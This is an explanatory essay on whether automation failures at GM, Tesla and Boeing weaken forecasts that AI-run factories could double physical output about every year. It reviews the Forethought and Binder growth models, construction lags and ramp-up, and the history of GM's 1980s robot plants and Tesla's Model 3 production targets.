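# What factory overautomation episodes imply for forecasts of an AI-driven industrial explosion

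## What is an AI-driven industrial explosion, and what has it to do with old car factories?

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of rapidly accelerating growth in physical production, which would begin once automated factories could build more robots and more factories without human labour. Factories today can make machines but not workers, so an owner who keeps adding machines soon has nobody to run them. If robots could do the workers' jobs, factories could make both the machines and the labour to run them, and growth would compound. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US government data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, compared with every few decades now.

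However, automation has disappointed some large manufacturers. General Motors, under its chief executive Roger Smith, turned to the Japanese robot maker FANUC to match the efficiency of its Japanese rivals but fell short, as RCR Wireless recounts. Tesla packed its Model 3 assembly line with robots and conveyors. In April 2018 Elon Musk called the excess a mistake and went back to using more people, according to Korosec (2018), *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*. Boeing spent four years on robots meant to fasten together the fuselage of its 777 airliner, then gave the job of fastening two main sections back to mechanics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing ditched the robots on its 777 line* (2019).

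Sceptics point out that these companies were rich, had good engineers and had every reason to succeed, yet still had to bring workers back. Forecasters reply that the old industrial arms, as Binder puts it, "could neither see nor think", so engineers had to program every motion in advance, and that AI would remove this handicap. But the two sides are often arguing about different quantities. A factory's failure to automate in 2018 might be evidence about when full automation will arrive, or about how fast production would grow afterwards, and these are separate numbers in a forecast.

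### The three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the usual version of the idea in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They present it as a rough research note and have limited confidence in its methods and conclusions. They divide the process into three stages.

In the stage of AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work but AI systems plan it. Workers might wear phones whose cameras and microphones let software track what they are doing and advise them in real time, while other software coordinates whole projects. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better direction would roughly double workers' output, better-run firms would triple it, and people moving from office work to manual work would double it again. Multiplied together and rounded, these gains would raise output about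 tenfold. This rise happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently human bodies can work. They expect this stage to come first because it needs no new robots.

Fully autonomous robot factories come next. Robots and other machines take over the physical work, including making more of themselves. No single robot needs to copy itself, because a whole network of factories can reproduce together, with some making parts for the machines that make parts for other machines. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought suggests that the first doublings under full automation would take "on the order of a year", but the estimate in an appendix to the same note is "a few years", so these figures are rough.

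The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger structures. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones (fruit fly populations can double in days), and by analogy Davidson and Hadshar put the eventual limit on doubling times at days or weeks. Davidson and Will MacAskill describe the same sequence in a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, but call the second and third stages "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing".

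Old car factories are relevant mainly to the transition from AI-directed human labour to autonomous factories, and have little bearing on nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar expect this transition to be gradual. As robots improve, people do a smaller share of the physical work, keeping the tasks at which they still have a strong advantage until no such tasks remain. GM, Tesla and Boeing were all partway through this transition, with machines and people sharing the work, and each tried to automate more than its machines could handle.

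### From an empty site to full output

The phrase "factories that build factories" covers many different tasks. The consulting firm Deloitte estimates that planning a new plant, which includes choosing a site and drawing up a detailed design, takes six to 24 months. Buying materials, putting up the building and installing the equipment then takes another 12 to 36 months, by the same estimate.

The range is wide because build times vary by type of plant and by country. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, note that Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial cars in eight months. They think a plant would take about six to nine months in China when demand is huge and money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Chip factories take much longer. Intel's *How a Semiconductor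 Factory Works* says a typical one takes three to five years and 6,000 construction workers to build, and has to house about 1,200 production tools costing millions of dollars each. Economists who model growth represent all of this as a construction lag, the delay between committing resources to new capital and that capital producing anything.

After a factory's equipment is installed, engineers still have to get it working. During this stage, called commissioning, they run the machines, then the whole system together, and fix whatever fails. The future operators should be there too. Deloitte's *Considering a greenfield manufacturing investment?* advises companies to hire key staff early enough to follow the installation and commissioning, so they get to know the plant.

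The next stage is ramp-up, the period between a factory's first product and its planned rate of output. Tesla, for example, made 260 Model 3s in the third quarter of 2017, 2,425 in the fourth, and 2,020 in a single week at the end of March 2018, when its target was 2,500 a week. Output starts low because nobody understands the new process very well yet. *Managing agile ramp-up projects in manufacturing* (Héraud, Medini and Andersen, 2023) lists machine breakdowns, slow set-ups and defective items among the usual problems, and notes that the workforce has to be trained at the same time. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* models a trade-off mathematically. Engineers learn by experimenting on the line, which takes up time when it could be making products to sell, but the earlier they learn, the longer they benefit.

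(Definitions vary here, which matters when comparing figures. Héraud and colleagues start the clock when the product and process designs are complete, so that commissioning falls inside their ramp-up. The narrower sense, starting at the first product, is more useful beside the growth forecasts, because the construction lag already covers what comes before.)

Robot factories also have to ramp up production. RoboFab, the plant where the American company Agility builds humanoid robots, makes roughly 150 to 500 a year against a stated target of 10,000, according to figures collected by Denain and Rivière. Production trouble may not explain the whole gap, since most buyers still want humanoids for research or marketing and there may not be demand for 10,000.

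After ramp-up, the plant reaches steady running, where the main measure is utilisation, the share of its possible output that installed equipment delivers. A line that could make 60 cars an hour and averages 45 has a utilisation of 75 percent. People load parts, inspect products, maintain the machines and deal with exceptions. An exception is an event outside a machine's normal cycle, such as a jammed or misaligned part, that somebody must clear before work continues. The newspaper article *Working Without Workers* describes one at a company that was running its plant unattended at night, on an order in a costly alloy. A die for bending the metal broke, and the machine could not alert anyone. Staff came in to find things all over the floor, and the losses from that night wiped out the quarter's profit.

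Denain and Rivière use a figure of 2,000 people to build one of Tesla's very large plants. Operating a battery factory takes about as many people as building it, while operating a car factory takes two to three times as many. A car plant of that size would therefore need perhaps 4,000 to 6,000 people to run it.

Steady running does not last either, because products change, and each change sends part of the plant back to an earlier step. Ford's conversion of its Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles took eight to ten months. Even a modest changeover follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Quicker reaction, lower variability* (2017) describes how production stops while workers set up the new process, and how jams and stoppages are then frequent until the line runs steadily again.

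These early troubles would matter more in an industrial explosion than they do now. Most manufacturing today takes place in plants that finished ramping up long ago. If an economy's stock of factories doubled every year, at least half of that stock would always be less than a year old. On the forecast path, much of the economy's capacity would therefore still be ramping up, unless AI made ramp-ups much shorter.

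### Dark factories and too many robots

A lights-out factory is a plant, or part of one, that its owner intends to run with no people on the production floor. The standard example is FANUC, whose robots build machine tools and can run unsupervised for as long as 30 days. In a 2003 CNN interview quoted by RCR Wireless, an executive said the company turns off the air conditioning and heating as well as the lights. This case is some evidence in the forecasters' favor, because machines making machines for a month without supervision is close to what they have in mind.

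A lights-out factory is still some way short of full automation. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that lights-out operation moves human work elsewhere without eliminating it. People still handle exceptions, supervise and do maintenance, and the cost of this work is one of the main factors in whether the plant is profitable. Full automation in the forecasters' sense is much stricter, because machines must do every task needed for production, including constructing the building and installing, commissioning and repairing the equipment. A lights-out chip plant could still have needed Intel's 6,000 construction workers to build it. The best-known failures involved assembly work inside the plant, so they provide almost no evidence about automating construction.

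Overautomation means automating tasks that machines then do less reliably, or at higher total cost, than people would, so that output or quality suffers. At Boeing, the robots working on the outside and inside of the fuselage panels fell out of sync, and workers had to finish incomplete jobs after the jets had left the factory. Boeing had misjudged which tasks to automate in two sections of one aeroplane, and it changed the division of work there without abandoning automation. According to Boeing's *777 Quality Information*, computer-controlled drills on flexible tracks now make the holes in the forward and aft sections, mechanics put in the fasteners by hand, and robots still assemble the mid-fuselage.

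Whether such cases should count against a forecast depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. Denain and Rivière use wartime mobilisation to estimate how fast robot production could grow after a sudden jump in demand. American output of fighter planes was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year before the shock of the Second World War and by a factor of 2.8 a year after that shock. This comparison makes very fast growth in robot factories look achievable, while a comparison with GM, Tesla and Boeing suggests missed targets and rehired workers. None of these cases involved a factory run by the kind of AI that the forecasts assume, so choosing a reference class requires an argument about what made the old projects slow or fast and whether those causes would still be present.

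### Date, speed and cap

Three questions run together in most discussions of this subject, and they need different evidence.

The date is when full automation arrives. Binder leaves it open, saying that nobody knows whether human-level AI will come in 2030 or 2050, but argues that slow adoption by industry would add a few years at most. Overautomation episodes bear most directly on the date, because they are cases where people thought machines were ready for a job before they were. A forecast could still be right about what follows full automation even if its date were off by ten years.

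Speed is how fast production grows once machines can do all the work. The yearly doubling is an estimate of this speed, and Binder finds that the doubling time stays well under two years after allowing for construction lags. Growth would be slower during the build-out beforehand, with overall production taking several years to double, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and a shortage of the tools to make them. The yearly doubling estimate starts from full automation, so a failure to reach full automation cannot refute it. Long ramp-ups and low utilisation could refute it if they would persist in plants run by AI, because they reduce what a given stock of equipment produces.

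The cap is the level of output at which the remaining human work stops further growth. Suppose people must still do a fraction *h* of the production work they do today, the workforce stays the same size, and this remaining work grows in proportion to output. Output can then rise to 1/*h* times its present level before it needs more workers than there are. Binder's example is one task in 20, which allows 20-fold growth, or a little over four doublings. With one task in five, the limit would be fivefold growth, or a little over two doublings.

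The arithmetic assumes that people released from the automated tasks can do the remaining ones, which is more plausible if those tasks are packing boxes than if they are repairing chip-making tools. Binder also expects that by the time production has grown 20-fold, someone will probably have worked out how to automate the rest. That may well be true, but it is another prediction about when tasks will be automated, this time the ones that have gone unautomated the longest.

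A single episode can provide evidence on all three questions. Tesla's scrapped conveyors are evidence about the date, its missed weekly targets are evidence about speed, and its decision to put people back on the line is evidence about the cap. But all three come from the same bad year at one company, so a forecaster who makes each estimate more pessimistic as if each were independent evidence would count some of the same problems three times.

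## How do forecasters arrive at an economy that doubles in about a year?

The forecasts start from the ratio of a factory's value to the value of the factory equipment it makes each year. Suppose a factory worth $1 billion makes $1 billion of new factory equipment a year. It reproduces its own value in one year, and if machines supply all the labour, the new equipment can then do the same. A factory that made only $500 million a year would take two years. Forecasters differ mainly in how they measure the two values and in what they add to the ratio afterwards.

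### Two estimates from market prices

Davidson and Hadshar apply the ratio to American manufacturing in an appendix to their Forethought note. In 2022 the sector held about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. It added about $2.6 trillion of value, which means the worth of its output minus the materials and services it bought. Dividing the capital by the yearly value added gives 2.1 years. (The appendix prints the formula upside down, with value added on top, and gives both amounts in billions. Neither slip changes the answer, because the worked examples use the ratio the right way up and both amounts are out by the same factor of a thousand.)

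Davidson and Hadshar then make a small correction to this figure for construction time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but determined companies have built them faster. The ratio also leaves out the cost of labour, which is very roughly half of all costs today. Robots would probably be cheaper than people, and Davidson and Hadshar expect that running plants day and night would more than make up for the cost of the robots. They also think very capable AI running the equipment could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings the estimate to a year or less.

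The last correction accounts for nearly all of the adjustment, and it is the least certain number in the calculation. Davidson and Hadshar base it on the gains they expect in their first stage, twofold for workers and threefold for firms. They base the threefold gain on how far the best firms are ahead of the average. Together the two gains would justify a factor of six, but they think that is too aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly.

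They also leave out the effect of reinvestment, which would help their case. Dividing capital by output gives the time a fixed set of factories needs to produce its own value, but new factories would start producing before the whole set had been duplicated. With continuous reinvestment, the growth rate would be 2.6 divided by 5.4, or 0.48 a year, and the doubling time would be 1.4 years. But the ratio leaves out wear and tear, and it covers only manufacturing, while a growing economy would also need more mines and power stations.

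The Forethought note also estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume a robot could do six times as much, because it would work day and night (a factor of three) and match the most productive people (a factor of two), so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. They estimate that making one would cost $100,000. Dividing that cost by yearly earnings gives 0.42 years, or five months. The note prints this formula upside down too, but five months is the right answer.

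The forecasters think five months is too short. Today's price for a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, since the owner spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each generation of factories would have to pay for itself in one year, and this charge would rise tenfold. With a two-year doubling time it would rise fivefold. Over two years a robot would earn 4.8 times as much as it does in five months (the note's figure is six times), so costs and earnings would roughly balance even if the factory charge made up the whole of today's price. If it made up 30 percent, they would balance at a doubling time of about 1.3 years.

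To double the number of robots in five months, companies would also have to build factories in weeks, perhaps 50 times faster than now, which would be expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then halve it because they assume that about half the cost of making a robot is human mental work, which AI would do almost for free. The result is again about a year or less, though they trust it less than the manufacturing ratio.

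Both estimates are roughly one to two years before the reduction for AI, which is a judgement about how well AI would run factories. As a sanity check, the forecasters point out that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years at times. But those industries drew workers, parts and electricity from a much larger economy, whereas a whole economy has to supply all of these itself.

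### A two-industry example

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, deals with this problem by following 398 American industries at once. The aim is to find the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all output beyond upkeep in the best proportions. An invented economy with two industries shows how this works.

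One industry makes machines and the other makes materials. Making $100 of machines uses $40 of materials, and making $100 of materials uses $20. Each industry needs $1 of installed machines for every $1 of goods it produces in a year. A tenth of the machines wear out each year, and robots do all the work for free.

Suppose the economy makes $100 of machines a year, which takes $40 of materials. The materials industry has to produce $50, because it uses $10 of its own output. If each dollar of yearly output requires a dollar of installed machines, the two industries need $150 of machines. Of these, $15 wear out each year, which leaves $85 of the $100 of new machines for expansion. The economy can therefore grow at a continuous rate of 85/150, or 57% a year, and double in 1.2 years.

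The doubling time in this example depends on how much output is reinvested and how much each machine produces. If people took $30 of machines a year for their own use, only $55 would be left for expansion, growth would fall to 0.37 per year, and doubling would take 1.9 years. If every machine produced 25 percent more, the same output would need only $120 of machines, growth would rise to 0.73 per year, and doubling would take just under a year. Better utilisation reduces the equipment the economy has to copy, though not the materials that go into each product.

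For many industries, the same bookkeeping becomes a matrix equation:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* is the list of how much each industry produces in a year, and *g* is the growth rate. Per dollar of output, *A* is what each industry uses up, *D* is what it needs to replace worn-out capital, and *B* is the capital it must hold. A standard theorem about matrices of this kind guarantees a single highest growth rate and a single mix of industries that can sustain it, and a computer can find both.

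### What the American data give

Binder fills in *A* from the US government's 2017 tables, and *B* and *D* from official records of the equipment and structures that industries own and how fast these lose value, typically 10 to 20 percent a year for equipment and 2 to 4 percent for structures. Binder also counts roads, water systems and public power companies, because private factories depend on them.

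Robots and computing are then added as two extra industries that replace people. In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees because it runs almost continuously. Replacing any worker, physical or office, also takes computing, and one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, provides enough to replace about 130 workers.

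The growth rate also depends on how intensively the economy uses its equipment. Binder's "current" level is the level at which American plants actually operate. The "emergency" level comes from a Census Bureau survey of how much plants could produce if they ran around the clock, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. Each row of the table below adds one complication to those above it.

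| What the calculation includes | Growth a year (doubling time), current utilisation | Growth a year (doubling time), emergency utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) |
| Construction lags | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
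| Some output consumed | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |

"About a year" is therefore a fair summary of the doubling time for an economy that runs its plants around the clock and reinvests nearly everything. With ordinary utilisation and substantial consumption, the doubling time in the same model is three years. Binder expects a robot economy to exceed the emergency level, because robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than people. If every plant ran all 168 hours of the week, the ceiling would be 1.26 a year before mining costs and lags. But the emergency figures describe what established plants could do, and nobody has measured a young, fully automated factory running that way.

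The result is not specific to the United States. With coarser data and free labour, Binder gets 0.39 for Germany, 0.50 for Japan and 0.68 for France, compared with 0.54 for the United States on the same data.

The growth rate is more sensitive to the cost of automation. Binder wrote in August 2026 that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate significantly, but the tables in the LessWrong series contradict this. In them, making robot bodies ten times as expensive and computing needs ten times as large cuts growth from 0.56 to 0.33 a year at current utilisation, and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1. That cut of two fifths is significant, although the remaining growth would still be extraordinary by historical standards. It matters here because factory history can provide evidence of automation costing more than planned.

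Averages could also hide a bottleneck, such as cutting-edge chips, which need very specialised machines with long lead times. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, and that it could order more of them earlier. Binder also concedes that the tables might not show a shortage of one product if they group it with products that are easier to make.

### How delays enter the calculation

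In the simplest version of the model, new equipment starts working as soon as it is made. Binder then adds a construction lag of length *L*. During the lag, the economy and the capital it needs grow by a factor of *e*^(*gL*), where *g* is the growth rate, so the calculation multiplies the capital terms in the equation by this factor. Because the factor depends on *g*, the calculation starts with a trial value of *g*, computes the factor, solves for a new *g* and repeats until the two values match.

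In the two-industry example, a lag of half a year cuts the growth rate from 0.57 to 0.44 per year and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 1.6. The American data show a similar effect. At emergency utilisation, a lag of half a year for buildings and about five weeks for equipment cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.66. With lags of two years for buildings and half a year for equipment, it falls to 0.46, a doubling time of 1.5 years.

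These lags are shorter than the construction times people usually quote. Materials arrive throughout construction, so a factory that takes six months to build ties up the average beam or motor for only about three. A two-year lag in the model therefore corresponds to a four-year construction time. This supports the forecasters' case, because it means slow construction alone cannot turn a one-year doubling time into a ten-year one.

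But this kind of lag only delays production. When it ends, the plant immediately runs at full utilisation, whereas real plants have to ramp up. If a plant's output climbed steadily from zero to the planned rate over a year, it would lose half a year's production, which would have about the same effect as another six months of lag. Binder's equipment lag allows for installation and commissioning, and a later version of the model adds commissioning time for chip factories and other heavy processes, but the model still leaves out most of the slow climb that follows.

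### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries to grow this fast. Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of American output now but 17 percent in the fastest-growing mix, and construction would have to rise from under 5 percent to almost 20 percent. In the two-industry example, suppose the economy has the same $150 of machines but uses only $20 of them to make more machines and the rest to make materials that people consume. It makes $20 of new machines a year, but $15 of those replace worn-out ones. The remaining $5 expands the stock by only 3 percent in the first year, although growth would speed up if those added machines were used to make more machines.

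The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how quickly the real economy could make this change. The model has 71 industries and starts with full automation. An imaginary planner decides where to invest, without letting people's consumption fall below today's level. Whatever products the planner ultimately wants, the best long-term plan is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to making those products later.

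Binder uses energy output to judge the size of the whole economy, because everything needs energy and energy output grows more slowly than the other essential industries. At emergency utilisation with no lags, energy output doubles in 2.4 years. With a half-year lag and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. The most plausible combinations give four to five years for the first doubling. With a one-year lag and 30 percent reinvested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Binder also finds that the number of robots grows at roughly the pace Denain and Rivière estimate for robot production.

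Delays affect the transition much more than the long-run growth rate. If the economy reinvests as much as it can, a half-year lag moves the first doubling of energy output from 2.4 years to 4.1, and a one-year lag moves it to 5.6. Each extra month of lag postpones the first doubling by more than three months, because the economy has to build machine-making capacity before it can build much else. Evidence of slow factory start-ups would therefore matter most for forecasts of these early years. Binder acknowledges that lags may be longer at first, while people and machines are still learning to automate construction, but points out that companies may have shifted towards automation and capital goods before full automation arrives.

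The size of the initial investment has a limited effect on the timing. In a simpler version of the calculation, investors put 13 percent of national output each year into a separate robot economy, which takes about five years to grow as large as the old one. If they put in only 0.1 percent a year, it takes about twelve years, because compounding makes up for most of the smaller start.

### Why some estimates are faster

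All the figures so far assume that factories keep using 2017 production methods, with robots in place of the workers. Binder argues that those methods suit human workers at human wages and would suit a robot economy poorly. If the methods can change, but without any new technology, Binder's central range for the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

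Some of this gain comes from removing things that exist only because people work in a company, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Together with shorter construction lags, this brings growth to 0.88 a year. Binder has more confidence in this step than in the others, but it requires almost all the workers to be gone, because a factory that still needs technicians also needs somewhere for them to park, wash and eat.

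Better management adds less. An American factory near the top of its industry gets roughly 50 percent more output than the average one from the same inputs. Binder assumes AI could close only about a third of the gap between strong and weak plants, because the rest comes from factors such as location, pricing and measurement error. This is far more cautious than the Forethought estimate of a two- to fourfold gain.

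Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. At these growth rates, a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of the economy for nearly all of that time, so building cheaper machines that wear out sooner would make more sense. Because robot labour would be so cheap, factories could also go back to methods that used more labour and less machinery. Binder calculates that the maximum growth rate implied by American production methods has more than halved since 1947, as companies replaced workers with expensive equipment. A 1947 steel mill with robots doing the workers' jobs might be a better investment than a modern one.

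GM and Tesla filled their plants with specialised machinery to save labour, whereas the fastest-growing robot economy might use simpler plants with a great many robots doing what people used to do by hand. A failure of specialised machinery would therefore be weaker evidence against such an economy, provided the robots were as adaptable as the workers they replaced.

Forecasts of faster growth depend more on how quickly new plants start working. In a single-industry economy that would grow at 0.8 a year without any delay, a half-year lag lowers growth to 0.59, a cut of about a quarter. If the economy would otherwise grow at 2 a year, the same lag lowers growth to 1.13, a cut of more than two fifths.

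In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers more advanced technology and looks at energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to build it. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produced 10 megajoules a day would have a payback time of ten days. Binder calculates that for a very light solar power system, designed to last only a year, energy supply would permit doubling in weeks. This limit accounts only for energy, and making chips or robots could well be slower.

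Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. In their simplest model, a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold. In their conservative scenario, it grows fivefold every year once AI matches human researchers, or about ten-millionfold over the decade. They accept that physical experiments would slow progress, but think the margin is large enough to make up for this. Their figures are for research effort and technology, so they bear on how quickly robots and factories might improve, but not on how fast companies could build the improved factories.

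Growth also speeds up in Forethought's industrial forecast. Davidson and Hadshar use experience curves, which track how the cost of a product falls as producers make more of it. They estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after three doublings in the number of robots, and those took a year each, the next three would take six months each.

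### What factory history can test

The Forethought and Binder estimates don't independently confirm each other. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the comparison of capital with value added, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on the LessWrong series. Both estimates also rely on the same official statistics about American capital. Economic theory offers some separate support. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automating research. But all of these results assume full automation, so their agreement is no evidence that it will happen.

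The table lists the inputs for which old factories could provide evidence. Ramp-up has no separate row because it would enter these models through utilisation or lag. Both estimates of a yearly doubling assume that no work is left for people, although Binder separately considers what would happen if people still did one task in 20.

| Input | Forethought | Binder | Factory evidence that could test it |
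|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | Assumes plants and robots work day and night | Includes four levels, based mostly on surveys of existing plants, and assumes new plants reach them at once | Output of new automated plants compared with what their equipment could produce |
| Lag | Makes a rough allowance for the time and cost of building factories | Includes fixed delays for buildings and equipment, but almost no gradual ramp-up | Time from starting construction to planned output |
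| Residual human labour | Assumes none | Assumes none in the growth rates | Hours that people still work in highly automated plants |
| Equipment cost | Includes $100,000 for a robot and the present value of other capital | Includes $30,000 for a robot body, plus computing, and tests a tenfold increase in both | Full cost of automated lines, including repairs and abandoned machines |
| Full automation | Takes it as the starting point for both estimates | Takes it as the starting point for the growth rates and the transition | Whether companies that planned to automate a job managed to do so |

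## What happened when GM, Tesla and Boeing tried to replace assembly workers?

General Motors, Tesla and Boeing each planned to automate specific jobs in specific plants, so we can compare their plans with what happened. All three ended up with a mix of people and machines. The evidence is uneven. Tesla reported its output every quarter, Boeing has given few figures, and much of what people repeat about GM's robots comes from journalists writing years later.

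### General Motors in the 1980s

GM lost $763 million in 1980, only the second losing year in its history. Its chief executive, Roger Smith, returned from a visit to a Toyota factory convinced that GM had to automate to compete, as Armstrong and Shah recount in *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*. In 1982 the company announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, where 4,000 robots would run production. GM hoped they would make the plant more flexible and cut up to two years from its five-year production cycle. Across the whole company, GM aimed to go from 302 robots in 1980 to 14,000 by the end of the decade, according to Weber (2008), in *GM Centennial*.

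In 1986, GM opened a far smaller plant in Saginaw. Saginaw Vanguard was a test facility for making axles, with 12 assembly cells and just over 50 robots. GM planned to have 42 hourly workers cover two shifts and to run a third shift with nobody in the plant.

In 1987 tests, GM's Saginaw Vanguard plant switched from one axle design to another in less than ten minutes, so the robots provided some of the flexibility GM wanted. Cutting metal also went fairly well. But when *‘Learning laboratory’ aims to perfect automation concepts* (Kochan, 1988) described the $52 million project, the machining area was fully operational while the assembly area had barely reached commissioning. GM had not yet built the automated system for kitting, or gathering the parts that each assembly job needs. The plant began supplying axles for GM's cars in 1988, but it never reached its lights-out goal, and GM closed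 it in August 1992. Weber notes that GM later used some techniques from Saginaw Vanguard in other plants.

The Detroit-Hamtramck plant was a much bigger risk, because GM needed it to produce cars for sale. It opened in 1985, cost $500 million, and had 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles (driverless carts that carry parts or car bodies). These figures come from *GM's Plants*, a University of Texas student project based on press reports from the time.

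Its first year went badly. Ars Technica's *Experts say Tesla has repeated car industry mistakes from the 1980s* (2018) quotes a description from *Comeback*, a 1994 book by Paul Ingrassia and Joseph White. Painting robots sprayed each other instead of the cars, and GM had to truck the cars across town to a 57-year-old Cadillac plant for repainting. A huge welding machine called a robogate sometimes smashed a car body. When that happened, or when a welding machine stopped, the whole line stopped, and workers stood around while managers called in the contractor's technicians. Ingrassia and White blame GM for installing everything at once, with no spare equipment to use while engineers fixed the faults.

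The University of Texas project, drawing on a 1991 article in *The Economist*, adds that robots fitted the wrong equipment to cars and that the guided vehicles often broke down. GM had installed computers to monitor the machines, but the computers produced more data than the workers had time to read, so nobody corrected the robots soon enough. A year after opening, the Hamtramck plant was running at half capacity.

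The half-capacity figure is more useful for forecasting than the stories about paint. Repenning and Kieffer (2025), in *A case study to consider for AI adoption*, mention robots that welded doors shut, but neither they nor the other accounts indicate how often such mishaps happened. Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution* reports that some of GM's new factories, not just one, ran at 50 percent of capacity because of glitches in their computer systems.

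The robots don't seem to have saved much labour either. In late 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported that two of GM's newest automated plants, one of them in Detroit, employed substantially more people and were less productive than many of its American competitors' older factories. Robert Lutz, a senior executive at several car companies including GM, gives one reason in the Tuck School of Business case study. Automation removed workers from the line but required technicians and other support staff, who were much more expensive.

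GM was already retreating by then. It had planned to build its next family cars, code-named GM10, without a fixed assembly line. Guided vehicles would carry each body between workstations, so that a car with a fault could go to a repair bay without holding up the others. But the software was late, and to avoid delaying the cars, GM went back to an ordinary moving line, which The Christian Science Monitor calls "the most recent production method that worked". (GM's most productive American plant at the time was a relatively low-tech one it ran jointly with Toyota.) GM also decided to start its new Saturn plant at 200,000 cars a year instead of 500,000, although this was partly because it was short of cash.

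GM kept using robots, however. Its plant in Lordstown, Ohio, had automated more than 90 percent of body welding as early as 1970, compared with 20 to 40 percent at traditional car plants. The Lansing Grand River plant, which opened in 2002, had 338 welding robots in its body shop. That was more robots than the whole Hamtramck plant had in 1985, although Lansing Grand River was about half the size.

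GM's Hamtramck plant, now called Factory Zero, has recently acquired more than 50 collaborative robots, which are designed to work close to people (Weber 2026, *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City*). They help workers attach body panels, according to the Miami Herald's *GM Cut 1,000 Workers at Its EV Plant, Then Added Robots*. The workers' union is angry that GM added the robots after cutting 1,000 workers, but ITIF's *No, 50 Robots Didn't Replace 1,000 GM Workers* (2026) argues that weak demand for electric vehicles is a likelier cause of the job cuts. Forty years after its first attempt, GM is again using robots to fit parts to cars at the plant, but on a small scale and alongside people.

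It is hard to say how much GM's original effort cost. Published totals run from about $40 billion to $90 billion and cover different things. The best source is F. Alan Smith, then GM's chief financial officer, whom the Tuck School of Business quotes. In 1986 Smith put spending on GM's car business since 1980 at $45 billion, with another $34.7 billion planned up to 1989, which would make about $80 billion for the decade. He pointed out that the $34.7 billion alone could have bought both Toyota and Nissan. But these totals are for the whole car business, and Weber's figure of $40 billion is for a capital spending programme that included many new plants. Lean Blog (2016) describes $90 billion as the price of pursuing a lights-out factory, which can't be right if GM's total spending on cars was lower than that. Nobody gives a separate figure for robots, so none of these numbers should be used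 in a forecast as the cost of failed automation.

### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla began making the Model 3, its first mass-market electric car, in July 2017. Two months earlier, Tesla (2017) had told shareholders that it would reach 5,000 cars a week sometime that year and 10,000 a week in 2018. In its August 2017 letter, Tesla said it was "confident" of making just over 1,500 cars by the end of September and reaching 5,000 a week by the end of December. The table compares these and later targets with actual output.

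| Date of Tesla's letter | Target | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Just over 1,500 cars in the third quarter of 2017 | 260 |
| August 2017 | 5,000 a week by the end of 2017 | 2,425 in the whole fourth quarter, or about 190 a week |
| November 2017 | 5,000 a week by late in the first quarter of 2018 | 2,020 in the last week of March |
| February 2018 | 2,500 a week by the end of March 2018 | 2,020 |
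| February 2018 | 5,000 a week by the end of June 2018 | About 5,000 in the last week of June |
| August 2018 | 6,000 a week by late August 2018 | 5,300 in the last week of September |

Tesla therefore reached 5,000 a week about six months late, and a year after it had started production. The shortfall in cars was larger than this delay suggests. If Tesla had reached 5,000 a week on time and stayed there, it would have made 130,000 Model 3s in the first half of 2018. It made about 38,000, or 30 percent of that. (This uses 9,766 for the first quarter and about 28,600 for the second, which follows from the growth rates Tesla gave in its August letter.)

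Tesla had expected robots to make production faster and cheaper. In its November 2017 letter, the company described the Model 3 process as "vastly more automated" than that of almost any other car. Robots installed the seats, wheels and instrument panel, and joined the battery pack to the body. Engineers had also simplified the car to suit the machines. General assembly, the stage where components go into a painted body, had fewer than 50 steps, about 70 percent fewer than on a conventional line.

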